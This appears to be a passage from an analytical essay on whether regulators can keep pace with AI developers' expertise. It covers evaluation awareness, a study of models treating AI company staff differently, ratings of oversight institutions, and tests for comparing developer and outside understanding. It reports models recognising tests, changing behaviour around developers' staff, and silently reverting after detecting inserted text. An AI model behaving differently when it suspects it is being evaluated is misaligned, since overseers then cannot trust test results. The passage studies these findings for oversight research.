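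Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. An early study, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real use. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and was far more aware of its situation than earlier models. Models can also notice some of the tricks testers use, such as writing part of a model's answer and watching how it continues. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, spotted 9 to 35% of the inserted passages that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models often went back to their usual behaviour without mentioning that anything was wrong.

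More capable models don't always suspect tests more often, though. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models, hardly ever suspected that its behaviour was being tested in AISI's simulations.

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) tested whether models can recognise the user, a related ability, and whether they treat AI company staff differently. The researchers presented Claude with 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, a quarter were celebrities from other fields, and the rest were ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. In one, Claude had to choose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then say how confident it was that it would really act that way.

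Claude's confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users. It was 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Reported confidence was also lower with Askell than with ordinary users in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of those 22.

The effect didn't consistently get bigger or smaller in newer models, but it became harder to see. References to recognising the user appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and 64% of the older GLM-4.6's. The figure was less than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models, but still 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

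These results are a good reason to doubt that hiring evaluators will be enough. They are weaker evidence that developers' advantage is growing, because developers' own tests have the same problem, even if their records of real use help them. Developers may be worse placed in one respect, because models also change their behaviour around developers' staff.

### Rost's ratings of six arrangements

Rost looked for signs that oversight gets worse as AI gets more capable by rating six arrangements, in order of how far the AI's abilities exceed its overseers'. Each arrangement got a rating of strong, adequate, strained or failing on six questions:

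- **Legitimacy:** does it justify its decisions in terms that the people affected could accept?
- **Accountability:** do Bovens's stages of information, debate and judgment all work?
- **Corrigibility:** can outsiders correct or stop the system?
- **Non-domination:** can the people affected challenge decisions?
- **Subsidiarity:** does authority sit at the right level of government?
- **Resilience:** does oversight survive if one part of it fails?

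| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools such as COMPAS | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA and medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
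| Nuclear inspection, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Rost counts the strained and failing ratings in each case, leaving out nuclear inspection because it is only an analogy. The other five cases have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6, ordered from the least capable AI to the most. The counts rise roughly with capability, but Rost acknowledges that this trend depends heavily on the voluntary commitments, which have 6. Without them, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4.

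Rost also acknowledges the more basic problem that the most capable systems have the weakest institutions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated since 1906, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023, so ordering the arrangements by age would fit the ratings about as well as ordering them by capability. Six cases rated by one person can't separate the two explanations, and Rost says another analyst could reasonably change some of the ratings.

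Some of the ratings support the explanation that institutions are weak. AISI has a failing rating only for corrigibility, because it can't make a developer change or withhold a model. Parliament could give it that power however capable the models were. Rost expects legitimacy and non-domination to suffer most as AI surpasses its overseers, but both are already strained for COMPAS, a program that any statistician could understand.

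The ratings also cover only one moment, whereas the growth argument is about change over time. A better test would be to follow one institution as the systems it reviews get harder to assess. If the FDA starts to authorise generative AI devices, reviewers with the same powers and experience will face more capable systems, and a drop in the quality of their reviews would support the argument much more strongly than the ratings do.

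### Reasons to expect the gap to narrow

AI can make accountability forums, as well as developers, more capable. METR's investigators couldn't have examined the Hugging Face break-in within six days without AI agents, although the agents made mistakes. Wan and colleagues also found agents helpful for gathering information about companies, but still reviewed every item by hand. If agents become reliable enough to need only occasional checks, a small regulator could examine much more than it can now.

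Outsiders can also study models whose weights are public without asking the developer for permission. The best of these aren't far behind the best closed models:

- The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.
- Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the overall lag at four months, slightly longer than in October 2025.
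- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

A constant lag can be described as a growing gap. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, if the best open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, open models can handle tasks of about 7 hours. When both figures double to 24 and about 14 hours, the difference grows from about 5 hours to 10, while the lag and the ratio stay the same. The lag probably matters most to a forum because it determines how soon independent researchers can study a model of similar ability.

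An open model is still an imperfect substitute for the one a developer is defending. Zhong and colleagues repeated their full experiment on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and found similar shifts, but for different people. Askell, who had the largest overall effect on Claude, ranked 45th on GLM-5.2. None of the 16 open releases that Mozilla examined came with full details of the training data, so outsiders can study what these models do more easily than why they do it.

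Evaluation methods are improving too. When the AI Security Institute tested whether 23 models would admit to being AI, it used human-written questions in realistic scenarios. The wording of the question explained 26 to 37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18%. Testers who know this can avoid relying on a few artificial questions, which would give a misleading picture of any model.

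Some forms of oversight, such as shutdown powers and strict liability, depend much less than others on understanding the model. Better laws could therefore make developers more accountable even if the gap in expertise grew.

### When developers understand less too

Developers may stop understanding their own systems as AI does more of the research, although both sides of this debate tend to assume they will continue to. If agents choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, a developer's staff may know that a new training method works without knowing why. The gap in expertise between developer and forum could then narrow even as both came to understand the system less.

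There are already signs of this. Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to interpret the company's own training records. Zhong and colleagues don't know why companies' models treat particular people differently, but they think it unlikely that the companies deliberately trained them to do so.

But these examples don't show that developers understand less than they used to. They may understand more every year while their systems grow in complexity even faster. They also have the best AI tools for studying their own models, so they could keep their lead over forums even if the part of the system that nobody understands kept growing.

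The distinction matters because the size of the gap doesn't show which of these is happening. Suppose a forum has 100 questions about a model. The example uses invented numbers to compare how many the developer and the forum, with its advisers, could each answer if both had the same records.

| | Developer can answer | Forum can answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Later, if developers pull ahead | 85 | 45 | 40 |
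| Later, if forums catch up | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Later, if both fall behind | 45 | 30 | 15 |

A legislature that measured only the gap would see the same improvement in the last two rows. In one, it could rely on its experts far more than before, but in the other, the two sides would agree mainly because neither knew the answer. Training more experts would help close an expertise asymmetry, but if both sides were falling behind, the better response would be research into how models work, or slower releases until someone could answer the questions.

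### Observations that would settle it

Forums could find out which way things are going by giving developers' staff and outside evaluators the same problems.

| What to observe | If developers pull ahead | If forums catch up | If both fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, written before release, of how a model will behave | The developer's are much better | Both are good | Both are poor |
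| Searches for a flaw that someone has planted in a model | The developer's staff find it more often | Both usually find it | Both miss it more often in newer models |
| Explanations of an incident | The developer's hold up in later tests, and outsiders have none | Both reach an explanation that holds up | Neither has one that holds up |
| Evaluators with the same access as staff | They can't follow explanations that turn out to be right | They reach the same conclusions by their own work | They find that the staff can't explain the results either |

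Whether the gap grows may well depend on what is being asked. Developers could pull ahead on which training methods work, because they have strong commercial reasons to keep learning and to keep what they learn secret. The bodies that hold them to account could catch up on whether a company followed its own safety rules, because an embedded evaluator can trace who ignored a warning. Ignorance shared by both sides seems most likely to grow about why a model behaves as it does. AISI's incomplete explanation of Mythos 5 doesn't establish that this ignorance is shared, because someone with Anthropic's training records might have explained more.

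Both groups would need the same records and similar AI tools, or the comparison would measure access and budgets instead of expertise. A developer might do badly on purpose, since a company that appears not to understand its model is harder to blame for hiding something. Paying staff for accurate predictions would reduce that temptation. Forums would have to repeat the comparison over several generations of models, because one round could show how large the gap is but not whether it is growing.
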